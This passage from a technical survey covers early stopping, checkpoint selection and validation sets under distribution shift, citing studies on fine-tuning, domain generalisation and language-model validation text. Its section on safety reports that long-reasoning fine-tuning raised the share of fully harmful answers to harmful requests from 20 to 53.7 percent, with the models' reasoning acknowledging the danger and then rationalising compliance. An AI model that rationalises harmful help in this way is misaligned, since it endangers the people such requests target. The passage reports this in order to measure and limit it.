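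They also stress that reinforcement learning generally did not beat the best SFT checkpoint on OOD data, but that comparison leaves out ID accuracy. Reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800 reached 19.7 percent OOD accuracy, the same as checkpoint 100, while its ID accuracy was 47.7 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for checkpoint 100. A developer who needs both kinds of accuracy would do better to continue SFT and then use reinforcement learning than to stop SFT at its OOD peak.

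### What changes in the weights

Jin and colleagues examined how forgetting changes the model by splitting each weight matrix W into three factors, W = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which set how strongly W stretches its input along each of a set of directions. U and V hold these directions, called singular vectors.

The singular values hardly changed during fine-tuning. Replacing the final model's values with those from the peak checkpoint barely affected its accuracy, but replacing its directions had a large effect. In Llama, restoring the directions in the first 10 and last 5 layers recovered OOD accuracy. Qwen's OOD accuracy changed much less.

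Part of this result follows from algebra. If Σ is nearly the same in both checkpoints, restoring all of U and V almost rebuilds the peak checkpoint's matrices, so its OOD accuracy has to return. Only the partial restorations are informative, and they worked clearly in one of the two models. In the plotted example, SFT and reinforcement learning rotated the directions by almost the same amount, so the size of the rotation can't explain why SFT loses accuracy that reinforcement learning regains.

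An experiment that changed the training procedure gives some better evidence. Jin and colleagues removed the part of each SFT update that would rotate the leading directions. At checkpoint 800, OOD accuracy was 11.5 percent, compared with 6.0 percent without the change, and ID accuracy was slightly higher. The benefit had disappeared by checkpoint 1100 but returned at checkpoint 1200. They describe the method as preliminary.

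### Losing the ability to handle longer inputs

OOD accuracy can also decline when a model trains from scratch. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on inputs of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then tested the checkpoints on retrieval tasks with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

With weight decay, performance on the longer inputs peaked at about 12,000 to 28,000 steps of an 80,000-step run. By the end, the model failed almost as soon as the input exceeded its training length. Without weight decay, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and the best retrieval score was 55 percent higher, but that score then fell to almost half its peak. Weight decay made the decline come sooner, although in the grokking experiments it was thought to favor the general solution.

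Dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero at each training step, largely prevented the decline. The best version scored higher after 12,000 steps than either of the other runs ever did, and its score fell much less afterwards. Vasylenko and colleagues got this improvement by moving dropout from its usual place, before a normalisation step, to just before each linear layer. With dropout in the usual place, the model did worse on simple retrieval than one trained with neither dropout nor weight decay.

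This experiment changed the regularisation but kept the data and the shift the same, so it shows that the best stopping point depends partly on the training settings. A developer who finds an early peak in out-of-distribution performance may be able to move the peak or flatten the decline after it by changing those settings.

### Earlier evidence for training on

Several older studies found that ID early stopping had led researchers to underestimate much of what a network could learn. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) studied systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar words and structures. Accuracy on the new combinations could keep rising after ID validation accuracy had levelled off, which happened early in training. On the COGS benchmark, longer training and several other changes together raised accuracy from 35 to 81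 percent.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty et al., 2023) describes a related effect, structural grokking. In one task, transformers turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second rule works for "The dog that is barking has eaten", giving "Has the dog that is barking eaten?" Transformers could learn to apply it to such sentences, but only long after their in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. Networks of intermediate depth did best.

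Sakai and colleagues (2022) trained object recognition networks long after in-distribution accuracy had converged, which they called late stopping. This substantially improved recognition of objects in unfamiliar orientations and lighting. Like the grokking experiments on arithmetic, these studies used fairly small networks and controlled shifts, so it is unclear whether large pretrained models behave the same way.

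### Decline and recovery in reasoning models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some of them do. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions, keeping only solutions that reached the correct answer. The run lasted eight epochs, or 640 steps. The table shows percentage scores averaged over three seeds, and the average length of answers to the science questions.

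| Step | Maths (ID) | Code | Science | Following instructions | Length of science answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 480 | 94.9 | 54.9 | 63.6 | 69.6 | 9,400 |
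| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After one epoch, at step 80, maths had improved by almost 13 points, but instruction following was still 6 points below its starting level. Between steps 160 and 480, the maths score rose by only 1.5 points while the science score rose by 11.9. A researcher who stopped at step 80 could easily conclude that fine-tuning on maths improves little else. Ren and colleagues argue that some earlier studies reached this conclusion because they trained too briefly.

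Choosing the checkpoint with the highest maths score from the full run works well, since it selects step 640, where science accuracy is 0.2 points below its best. Early stopping is riskier. With a patience of one evaluation, a developer who saw no gain in maths between steps 320 and 480 would stop training and keep step 320, where science accuracy is 3.6 points below its best.

Training the model on code produced a similar decline and recovery, which also appeared in several other model families. Some abilities recovered only partly. Granite-4.1-8B ended well above its starting level in maths and code, but its instruction following fell from 55.2 to 26.5 percent and recovered only to 42.3 percent.

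Ren and colleagues then compared three 640-step schedules to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of more steps. Scores are in percent.

| Number of problems | Batch size | Epochs | Competition maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

The two schedules with a batch size of 32 processed the same number of examples, but repeating 2,500 problems eight times gave a science score 13 points higher than going through 20,000 problems once. So a step count alone isn't enough to judge whether a run was long enough. The schedule with a batch size of 256 did best, but it processed eight times as many examples, so its lead may come from the extra computation as well as the greater variety.

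They made the schedule steadily more aggressive to find out when training goes too far. The default schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve to near zero. With this schedule, most scores stayed level or improved when they doubled the run to 16 epochs. Holding the learning rate constant for 16 epochs caused a late decline on some OOD tests. Doubling that constant rate lowered OOD scores broadly, along with maths accuracy. Several benchmarks still showed the early dip and recovery with a constant rate, so the cosine schedule does not cause them.

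### Response length as a signal

The length of the model's answers changed along with its accuracy. At step 20, its answers to science questions averaged 23,300 tokens, up from 1,000 before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues found that early checkpoints imitate the appearance of long reasoning but keep trying unproductive approaches. Later checkpoints write shorter answers and get more of them right. The tests limited answers to 32,768 tokens, so part of the early decline in accuracy probably comes from answers that were cut off before they reached a conclusion.

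Answer length may be a rough indicator of training progress, and it is easy to measure without knowing the correct answers. If answers are still very long but getting shorter, training may not have gone far enough. If they start to lengthen again late in the run, as they did in the most aggressive schedule, the model may be overfitting.

The timing is only approximate, though. On the code benchmark, answers were longest at step 40, when accuracy had already recovered from 15.5 to 38.6 percent. Long answers also don't guarantee a recovery. After 640 steps on the same data, the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B still wrote about 28,000 tokens per science question, and its accuracy had fallen from 14.3 to 9.4 percent. A developer can use answer length to decide which checkpoints to examine, but not to choose one.

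### The effect on safety

The training that improved science and code also made the model more likely to help with harmful requests. The share of 300 such requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 20.0 percent before fine-tuning to 53.7 percent at step 640. Ren and colleagues trained another model on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, and that model gave fully harmful answers to 23.3 percent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the long reasoning, not the maths.

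In many of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning contained a mention of the danger followed by an excuse to continue, such as an educational purpose. A pattern-matching program found such excuses in 67.3 percent of responses after training on long reasoning, compared with 6.3 percent before. A developer who keeps training to raise OOD accuracy therefore needs a separate limit on harmful behaviour, as in the selection rule for emergent misalignment.

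### Agents that improve while validation loss rises

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, saw a related pattern in models that act over many steps. They used two text simulations, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for school science. They fine-tuned on some groups of tasks and held others out, so a model that had learned to clean objects might be tested on heating them.

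Ferraz and colleagues found that success rates often kept improving after validation loss began to rise, especially on the held-out groups. They therefore stopped using validation loss to end training and trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld. They call the finding preliminary and recommend even longer runs when out-of-distribution performance is the main goal.

This result partly reflects the well-known conflict between loss and accuracy. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to an expert's next action, but an agent can succeed by taking different actions. So the result is better evidence against stopping on validation loss than against stopping on in-distribution success. Long training also did not remove the effect of the shift. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, one model completed 98.6 percent of the familiar kinds of ALFWorld task but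 34.4 percent of the unfamiliar kinds.

### Why the results differ

The card-game and reasoning experiments seem to support opposite choices, but they differ in almost every respect. The last column shows whether researchers have varied each factor within a single study.

| | Card game | Maths reasoning | Varied within one study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | short answers ending in a formula | long worked reasoning | yes |
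| Model | Llama 11B, Qwen-2.5 7B | mainly Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | yes |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, cosine schedule | 0.00005, cosine schedule | yes |
| Length | ID accuracy still rising at the end | ID accuracy nearly level | yes |
| Shift | a changed rule | new subjects and kinds of task | only in part |

The training data matter. When Ren and colleagues kept the maths problems but used short human solutions of mixed quality, the 14B model's code score ended at 20.4 percent, down from 37.5, and training longer brought little or no recovery. They also trained the model on long reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Its code score rose to 43.8 percent and its maths score from 77.8 to 91.5. Countdown closely resembles the card game, so training on a narrow arithmetic task doesn't have to damage performance elsewhere.

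Recovery also depends on model strength. With the same maths data and schedule, the 14B model recovered strongly, the 8B and 4B models recovered less, and the 1.7B model ended below its starting level in maths, code and science. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started out weaker at maths, gained less than 1 point in maths from Countdown. The card game experiments used models older than the Qwen3 family, which may have contributed to the forgetting, but the available experiments don't test that.

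The stress tests show that a high, constant learning rate can cause a late decline. That can't explain the decline in the card game, where Jin and colleagues used a cosine schedule and a rate fifty times lower than the default in the reasoning study. Because the rate was so low, their runs may still have been at an early stage. In the reasoning study, lowering the rate to a fifth of the default made the early losses worse, with instruction following at 40.5 percent after one epoch instead of 54.3. ID accuracy in the card game was still climbing when SFT ended, so a later recovery remains possible, although nothing in the measured curves suggests one.

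The kind of shift is perhaps the most plausible explanation. In the card game, a king is worth 10 in every training hand and never in the OOD test, so more training strengthens a rule that is wrong for the target, much like the spurious feature in the two-feature model. By contrast, checking a result or abandoning a failed approach is useful in maths, code and science. Even within the reasoning runs, results differed by target, as science scores rose while safety fell. But no experiment here tests the same checkpoints, from one model and one training set, on both a changed rule and a new subject, so this explanation rests mostly on a comparison between papers.

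Ren and colleagues note that they did not test every combination of data, model and schedule. Their experiments show that each factor can change the result, but not how much each contributes when several change together.

### Setting the length of a new run

A developer can't safely copy a stopping point from a paper that used a different model, dataset or target. It is better to train once well past the point where ID accuracy levels off and track the OOD scores. In the Qwen3-14B run, maths accuracy was within 2 points of its final value by step 160, while OOD scores rose until about step 480. For similar data, a reasonable first budget is therefore three times the number of steps ID accuracy takes to level off. Structural grokking can take far longer, so an OOD curve that is flat at the end of that budget may still rise later.

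Checkpoints should be close together early in training and further apart later. Ren and colleagues evaluated theirs at steps 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. Eight checkpoints at 80-step intervals would have missed the whole decline at step 20, and could also miss an early peak. The comparison should also include the original model, since it had the best OOD average in the Open-R1 test.

Before fixing a stopping rule, the developer should score these checkpoints on shifted data, as in the earlier check of ID accuracy. If OOD accuracy is still rising at the last checkpoint, the run needs to be longer. If it levels off when ID accuracy does and stays level, early stopping on ID accuracy is reasonable, with enough patience to continue past an initial dip. An early OOD peak that recurs across seeds is a reason to keep an earlier checkpoint, but only after comparing the OOD gain with the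 ID accuracy lost. A different learning rate, less weight decay or well-placed dropout is also worth trying, because it may remove the need to choose between ID and OOD accuracy.

With a cosine schedule, the learning rate at each step depends on the planned length of the run, so a run planned for one epoch differs from the first epoch of a longer run. In the reasoning study, a separate one-epoch run scored 54.3 percent on instruction following, compared with 58.2 percent after the first epoch of the eight-epoch runs. A developer who prefers an earlier checkpoint should therefore keep the saved copy. Before using a shorter schedule for later runs, the developer should test its final checkpoint on the shifted data too.

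## Building a validation set that represents the shift

When in-distribution (ID) accuracy is a poor guide, the best replacement is accuracy on labelled examples of the target data. Developers often cannot collect these before training ends, because they don't know which hospital or camera will supply the next images. They can still test checkpoints on a whole source held out of training, or on data they have shifted artificially, and choose the one that does best. Holding data back leaves less to train on, however, which can make the checkpoints worse.

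### Three protocols for data from several domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared three selection protocols with DomainBed, their software testbed for methods that train on several domains and must work on a new one. One of its datasets, PACS, has four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. If sketches are the target, the developer trains on the other three. For each training method, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. The protocols differ in how they choose among these combinations.

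Training-domain validation applies the usual rule to several domains. The developer sets aside 20 percent of the photographs, art and cartoons, trains 20 models on the rest, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out images, which include no sketches.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the shift with the domains at hand:

1. For each combination of settings, train one model on art and cartoons and score it on photographs.
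2. Do the same with art held out, and again with cartoons held out.
3. Average the three scores and choose the combination with the highest average.
4. Train a new model with that combination on all three domains.

With three training domains and 20 hyperparameter combinations, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation takes 60 training runs, plus a final one. The method assumes that the training domains and the target come from one larger population of domains. Three domains are a very small sample, however many images each contains.

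Oracle selection chooses a model by its score on target data. DomainBed trains 20 models on all three training domains for the same fixed number of steps, then scores the last checkpoint of each on held-out sketches. It allows only one query per run, which rules out early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set this limit because a developer with unrestricted access could train on the sketches, which would make the results meaningless.

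The table gives their results for ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training domains. Each figure is a target accuracy in percent, averaged over the target domains and three repetitions.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| RotatedMNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
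| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Leaving a domain out never beat the usual rule here and averaged 3.2 points lower. Most of that difference comes from ColoredMNIST, a dataset of digits with misleading colours. Over the other six datasets, the three protocols average 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 percent. They ranked in the same order, on average, for all nine training methods in the study.

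These results are more informative about training settings than about checkpoints. Oracle selection scored only the last checkpoint of each run, so its 1.9-point lead over the usual rule doesn't include any gain from choosing an earlier checkpoint. That restriction may also be why it scored slightly below the usual rule on Office-Home. Leave-one-domain-out ends by training a new model, which has no OOD score of its own. To pick one of its checkpoints, a developer would have to reuse a stopping point from the three earlier runs, which had less data and may have peaked at different steps. Alternatively, the developer could hold out one domain permanently and choose directly among that run's checkpoints.

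### What a held-out domain costs

In *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, Napoli and White (2024) measured how much performance models lose when a domain is permanently withheld from training. They trained 5,160 models in the DomainBed framework on six datasets, including tissue images, whale calls and wildlife photographs. In one condition, the validation set was a random part of the training domains. In another, it was a whole domain that the models never trained on. They used oracle selection in both conditions, which shows how good the available models were regardless of the validation set.

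With oracle selection, the models averaged 80.1 percent accuracy on the target after a random split and 76.9 percent with a domain left out. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, accuracy fell from 45.8 to 38.9 percent. Leaving out a domain therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, separately from any effect of how the checkpoint was chosen.

Even so, the models chosen with the held-out domain scored slightly higher on the target than those chosen with the random split, at 75.6 percent against 74.7. Better selection made up for worse training, since the held-out domain's choices came within 1.3 points of oracle selection with the same training data, whereas the random split's fell 5.4 points short. These gaps to the oracle are approximate, because its score isn't a true ceiling. On PACS, the models chosen with a held-out domain scored 83.7 percent, and the oracle's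 choices from the same condition scored 82.2.

Leaving a domain out for validation did badly in DomainBed. Napoli and White suggest that the loss of training data may explain this, which doesn't quite fit because DomainBed trains the final model on all the training domains. The settings chosen with a domain left out may still have been wrong for that final model, since a learning rate that suits two domains may not suit three. Either problem should shrink as the number of domains grows, because leaving out one hospital of twenty removes far less variety than leaving out one of three.

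### Internal and external validation in medicine

Medical data often come from several hospitals, which makes a held-out domain easy to define. In *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish between internal validation, which uses held-out data from the training sites, and external validation, which uses data from a site not used in training. They used external validation to pick the best model during training. For skin-lesion images, they trained on seven sites, validated on one in New York, and tested on another in New York and one in Sydney. To compare the two kinds of validation fairly, they used the same number of samples for each.

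The WILDS datasets come with out-of-distribution validation sets that are separate from the training and test data. Napoli and White cite WILDS as evidence that such sets lead developers to training settings that generalise better. In their own experiments on one of these datasets, the Camelyon17 tissue images, accuracy at a new hospital was 84.0 percent with internal validation and 85.6 percent with external validation. Each figure has a standard error of 1.0, so the difference could be noise.

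Oracle selection reached 88.3 percent with internal validation but only 85.4 percent with external validation, where the models trained on one hospital fewer. Selection by external validation was about as good as possible for that weaker set of models, while selection by internal validation fell more than 4 points short of the best possible result from the stronger set. A developer who could choose as well without giving up a hospital would have better models to choose from and lose little in choosing among them.

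### Splitting the data by clustering

Napoli and White's own method tries to do this, and it needs no record of where each example came from. It searches for the split in which the training part T and the validation part V differ most, while keeping the same mix of classes in both:

maximise ‖μ_T − μ_V‖, subject to |V_y| = h · |S_y| for every class y.

Here μ_T and μ_V are the average features of the two parts, S is the full dataset, S_y and V_y are the examples of class y in S and V, and h is the share of examples to hold out. A function called a kernel first maps the features into another space. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the averages in that space. With a suitable kernel, the MMD can detect any difference between two distributions.

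Trying every split is impossible, but Napoli and White show that the problem is equivalent to a standard one, k-means clustering with two clusters. The link is the identity

‖μ_T − μ_V‖² = |S| / (|T| · |V|) · (SSq(S) − SSq(T) − SSq(V)),

where SSq is the sum of squared distances between a set's points and their average. The sizes and SSq(S) are fixed, so the averages are farthest apart when T and V are each as compact as possible.

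For example, suppose there are four images with brightness 0, 1, 4 and 5, and no kernel is used. If T has the two dark images and V the two bright ones, the averages are 0.5 and 4.5, and the squared distance is 16. The right-hand side is also 16, from 1 · (17 − 0.5 − 0.5). If T has 0 and 4 and V has 1 and 5, the squared distance is 17 − 8 − 8 = 1. The method would choose the first split, training on the dark images and validating on the bright ones.

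The algorithm starts from an initial split and measures each example's distance from the average features of each part. It then reassigns the examples to make the total distance as small as the class quotas allow, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result is a local optimum, so a better split may exist. Without the quotas, the split might separate cows from camels. The features come from a network fine-tuned on the whole dataset, so that the split follows differences the model responds to.

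The table compares the target accuracy, in percent, of the models chosen with each method. In the row for blended images, the validation set is a random split whose images have been mixed with one another.

| Validation set | Camelyon17 | Whale calls | Car interiors | VLCS | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 84.0 | 76.4 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 80.3 | 38.7 | 74.7 |
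| One domain held out | 85.6 | 77.3 | 98.6 | 71.3 | 83.7 | 37.3 | 75.6 |
| Clusters, linear kernel | 87.2 | 78.0 | 98.4 | 76.9 | 82.7 | 43.0 | 77.7 |
| Clusters, Gaussian kernel | 87.3 | 78.3 | 98.6 | 75.2 | 82.3 | 40.1 | 77.0 |
| Blended images | 85.1 | 76.1 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 80.5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Oracle | 88.3 | 85.4 | 99.1 | 77.6 | 84.4 | 45.8 | 80.1 |

Clustering closed about half of the gap between the random split and oracle selection, after rescaling so that each dataset counts equally. Holding out a domain closed 28 percent, but the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. With oracle selection, models trained on the cluster splits averaged 80.2 to 80.4 percent, as good as those trained on a random split. Napoli and White picked datasets and training methods for which oracle selection clearly beat a random split, so the typical gain from clustering is probably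 smaller.

The evidence for the principle behind the method is weaker. Across five kinds of split, a larger MMD between training and validation data was correlated with higher target accuracy on five of the six datasets. But each correlation is based on five points, and only the one for Camelyon17 was statistically significant. The largest difference is also not always the relevant one. For example, a developer can learn little about a target with unfamiliar backgrounds from a split between dark and bright images.

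The quotas become a problem when there are many classes. If each class has two examples and half the data is held out, each side has to get one example from every class, which leaves little room to create a shift. In a test on whale recordings with artificial labels, the MMD fell from 0.221 with one class to 0.129 with 500. Napoli and White put the useful limit in that test at around 100 classes. The developer also has to split the data before training, because a checkpoint cannot be validated on examples it was trained on.

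### Blended and altered images

Another approach alters the validation examples and leaves the training set alone. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization*, adapt mixup, which blends two examples into a new one:

x_new = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. They blend only examples of the same class, so the label stays certain. A photograph of a dog laid over a cartoon of a dog is still a dog.

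They assume covariate shift and argue that, if the target is some mixture of the training domains, blended images cover every possible mixture and so come closer to the target than ordinary held-out data. But averaging two images is different from mixing two distributions. A mixture of photographs and cartoons contains ordinary examples of each, whereas mixup produces overlaid images that may resemble neither. Support for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

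Lu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of one training method from 82.6 to 89.7 percent on sensor recordings of physical activities, and from 82.1 to 83.0 percent on PACS. These gains reflect both the new validation set and a change to training. Napoli and White tested blended validation data without that change and found an average gain of half a point over a random split. This is about a tenth of the gap between a random split and oracle selection, and small enough to be noise.

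*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* builds a validation set by applying a wide range of alterations to images from a single domain. Choosing a training method with this set instead of an ordinary validation set raised accuracy by 15.4 percent in relative terms. Using it to tune the learning rate raised accuracy by only 1.6 percent, or 0.8 points at an accuracy of 50 percent. Checkpoints from one run are usually more alike than models from different training methods, so the gain from using it to select checkpoints is probably closer to the smaller figure. A developer who has class names but no spare images can also retrieve validation images from the web, as Wang and colleagues did for CLIP.

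### Validation text for language models

Language-model developers usually track the loss on documents held out from the training corpus, but a model with a lower loss may not be better at the tasks they want it to do, such as answering questions, writing code or solving problems. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model with 80 billion parameters, found that this held-out loss poorly predicted how models rank on benchmarks.

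The choice of validation text also affected the choice of learning rate. Yandex trained smaller models with various learning rates and used their validation losses to predict the best rate for the full model. The prediction was 0.00051 with the original validation set and 0.00082 ± 0.00021 with revised sets. A developer who tunes by validation loss is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, which texts the model should be good at.

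Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, build validation text around abilities instead of the training corpus. They grouped 16 benchmarks into six areas, such as knowledge, basic mathematics and code generation, and made a set for each area in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the concepts and patterns of reasoning behind the benchmark questions.
2. A search program finds passages about them in a large collection of web text.
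3. Another language model discards passages that are only loosely related.
4. A language model rewrites the rest as new explanations, questions and solutions of varying difficulty.

The resulting set contained 86,102 texts. Sun and colleagues scored each model or checkpoint by its average loss on the texts for one area, and fitted an S-shaped curve to convert this loss into a predicted benchmark score.

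For the knowledge benchmarks, Sun and colleagues compared three kinds of validation text across open models from several families. The mean squared error of the prediction was 0.0073 with the benchmark questions and answers, 0.0023 with the retrieved passages and 0.0007 with the rewritten texts. On a scale of 0 to 100, these correspond to typical errors of about 8.5, 4.8 and 2.6 points. The benchmark's own text did worst, which is a little surprising. They attribute this to its fixed format and narrow coverage.

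In a further experiment, a single model trained on a trillion tokens of one data mixture and then on a trillion tokens of another with more synthetic text. Ordinary validation loss jumped at the switch, so the same loss no longer corresponded to the same benchmark performance, but the relation between SuperValid loss and performance stayed consistent. This makes SuperValid loss useful for choosing checkpoints, because many developers now change the data mixture partway through pretraining, and ordinary loss can't fairly compare checkpoints from before and after the change.

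The evidence for late checkpoints is weaker. Most of the tests involve predicting the scores of very different models, and a wide range of ability makes any correlation look strong, as it did for image classifiers. An error of 2.6 points is too large to separate checkpoints whose scores differ by one point. Sun and colleagues list among the limitations that losses are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, but this doesn't apply within a run because all its checkpoints use the same tokenizer.

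Ordinary validation loss sometimes does track benchmark performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on new, repeated and paraphrased text from one corpus. They report that when loss on held-out documents from this corpus improved, benchmark scores improved too. Their results probably differ from those of Yandex and of Sun and colleagues because all their training text derived from the same source, whereas the others also compared models trained on different mixtures. The models Qin and colleagues trained were also much smaller. If the data mixture stays fixed throughout a run, ordinary loss is a reasonable first guide to general ability. After a change of mixture, or when one ability matters most, the developer needs validation text chosen for that purpose.

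### When the test set becomes a validation set

Scoring every checkpoint on the test set and reporting the best result biases that result upwards, because the test set has served as a validation set. A developer with labelled target data can avoid this by splitting the data. DomainBed's oracle protocol uses 20 percent of the target domain to choose a checkpoint and the other 80 percent to score it.

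Separate images do not remove all the leakage, however. The choice still depends on knowledge of the target domain, so the score is not evidence about unseen domains. A hospital that will use the model only on its own scans should choose the checkpoint with those scans, but a researcher who claims that a method works at new hospitals should not choose it with scans from the test hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who reports oracle results label them as such and state how access to the target was limited.

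In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much such access adds to accuracy. They compared oracle selection with ID validation on DomainNet and on NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by setting. They also tested a partial remedy, requiring a single checkpoint for several test domains instead of one for each. The gains are in percentage points.

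| Test domains | Separate choice for each domain | One choice for all three |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Choosing one model for all domains gains less than choosing one for each, because no single model is likely to be the best everywhere. Suppose one model scores 80 and 70 percent on two domains and another scores 74 and 75. Choosing separately gives an average of 77.5 percent, but either model alone averages about 75. Even the larger gains in the table are modest, though one point is enough to reorder methods in DomainBed, where no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average.

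SuperValid builds its validation texts from benchmark questions, so choosing a checkpoint with those texts uses information about the benchmarks. A fair final score therefore requires different benchmarks.

### Test data that leak through pretraining

Pretraining can also give a model information about the target domain. Most image models start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the "unseen" domain also consists of photographs, the model has in effect already been trained on similar images. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing linear probing, which trains only the last layer, with full fine-tuning. Each figure is the percentage accuracy on one domain after training on the others.

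| Target domain | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, art | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Office-Home, average of four domains | 67.9 | 65.5 |

On domains that resemble ImageNet, the pretrained features matched or outperformed features adapted to the training domains. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of leakage. They recommend evaluating methods with random starting weights or with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. With one self-supervised model, the pattern on Office-Home reversed, with fine-tuning scoring 57.3 percent and linear probing 43.4 percent.

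The feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described could produce the same pattern, whether or not the target resembles the pretraining images. The self-supervised result is inconclusive because those features may be harder for a single layer to use. So linear probing's advantage shows that pretraining contributes a great deal, but it doesn't show that the test is unfair.

A validation set can mislead a developer when pretraining covered its domain but not the target domain. On PACS, linear probing and full fine-tuning differ by 0.3 points on photographs but by 31 points on sketches. A developer who validated on photographs would therefore see no reason to prefer either method, even if the target were sketches.

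Benchmark questions for language models can appear word for word in the training corpus. Yandex searched the corpus for passages that shared word sequences with the questions and answers in its educational benchmarks, and removed the matches. This kind of search can miss paraphrases. A checkpoint that has memorised leaked questions will look better than it is, and later checkpoints have had more time to memorise them.

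### When the validation shift is not the deployment shift

Relying on a single validation domain is risky because a constructed shift will rarely match the real one. In this invented example, a developer has labelled scans from three hospitals whose data were not used in training. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training step | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
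| 400 | 80 | 71 | 76 | 6 |
| 800 | 84 | 70 | 78 | 2 |
| 1600 | 86 | 62 | 77 | 9 |

A developer with data only from hospital B would keep step 1600 and lose 9 points at hospital C. Step 800 is at most 2 points below the best checkpoint at all three hospitals, so it is the safest choice if the next hospital might resemble any of them. Comparing checkpoints by their lowest accuracy at any hospital would favour step 400, because hospital C is difficult for every checkpoint. Regret allows for that difficulty by comparing each checkpoint with the best one at the same hospital. Averaging also picks step 800 here. When Napoli and White chose by the worst validation domain instead of the average, target accuracy did not change significantly overall, but the results became more variable.

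The same table can be used to test the validation data, with no further training. The developer treats each hospital in turn as the target and checks how good the choice of checkpoint would have been with data from only one of the others. Choosing with hospital D loses 2 points at B and 1 at C, while choosing with B loses 9 points at C and 1 at D. Large losses suggest that results under one shift are a poor guide to results under another. Small losses are reassuring only if the real target is no more unusual than these hospitals.

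If a disease will be more or less common in the test data than in the validation data, a developer who knows how common it will be can measure accuracy separately for each class and weight the results accordingly. This works if the images within each class look much the same in both datasets. The weighting can change which checkpoint scores best. In the three chest X-ray collections that Nguyen and colleagues used, 4.9, 8.2 and 63.5 percent of the images showed pneumonia. Suppose one checkpoint recognises 70 percent of pneumonia cases and 95 percent of healthy patients, and another recognises 90 and 88 percent. The second is more accurate where pneumonia makes up 63.5 percent of the images (89.3 percent against 79.1), but the first is more accurate where it makes up 4.9 percent (93.8 percent against 88.1).

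Other differences need new data. If the target data will come from a new type of scanner, reweighting old scans won't show how the checkpoints handle it, so even a small labelled sample from that scanner is worth collecting. The sample may be too small to rank a hundred checkpoints reliably, but it can reveal a large failure in the two or three that score best on the constructed validation sets.

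## Choosing without labelled target data

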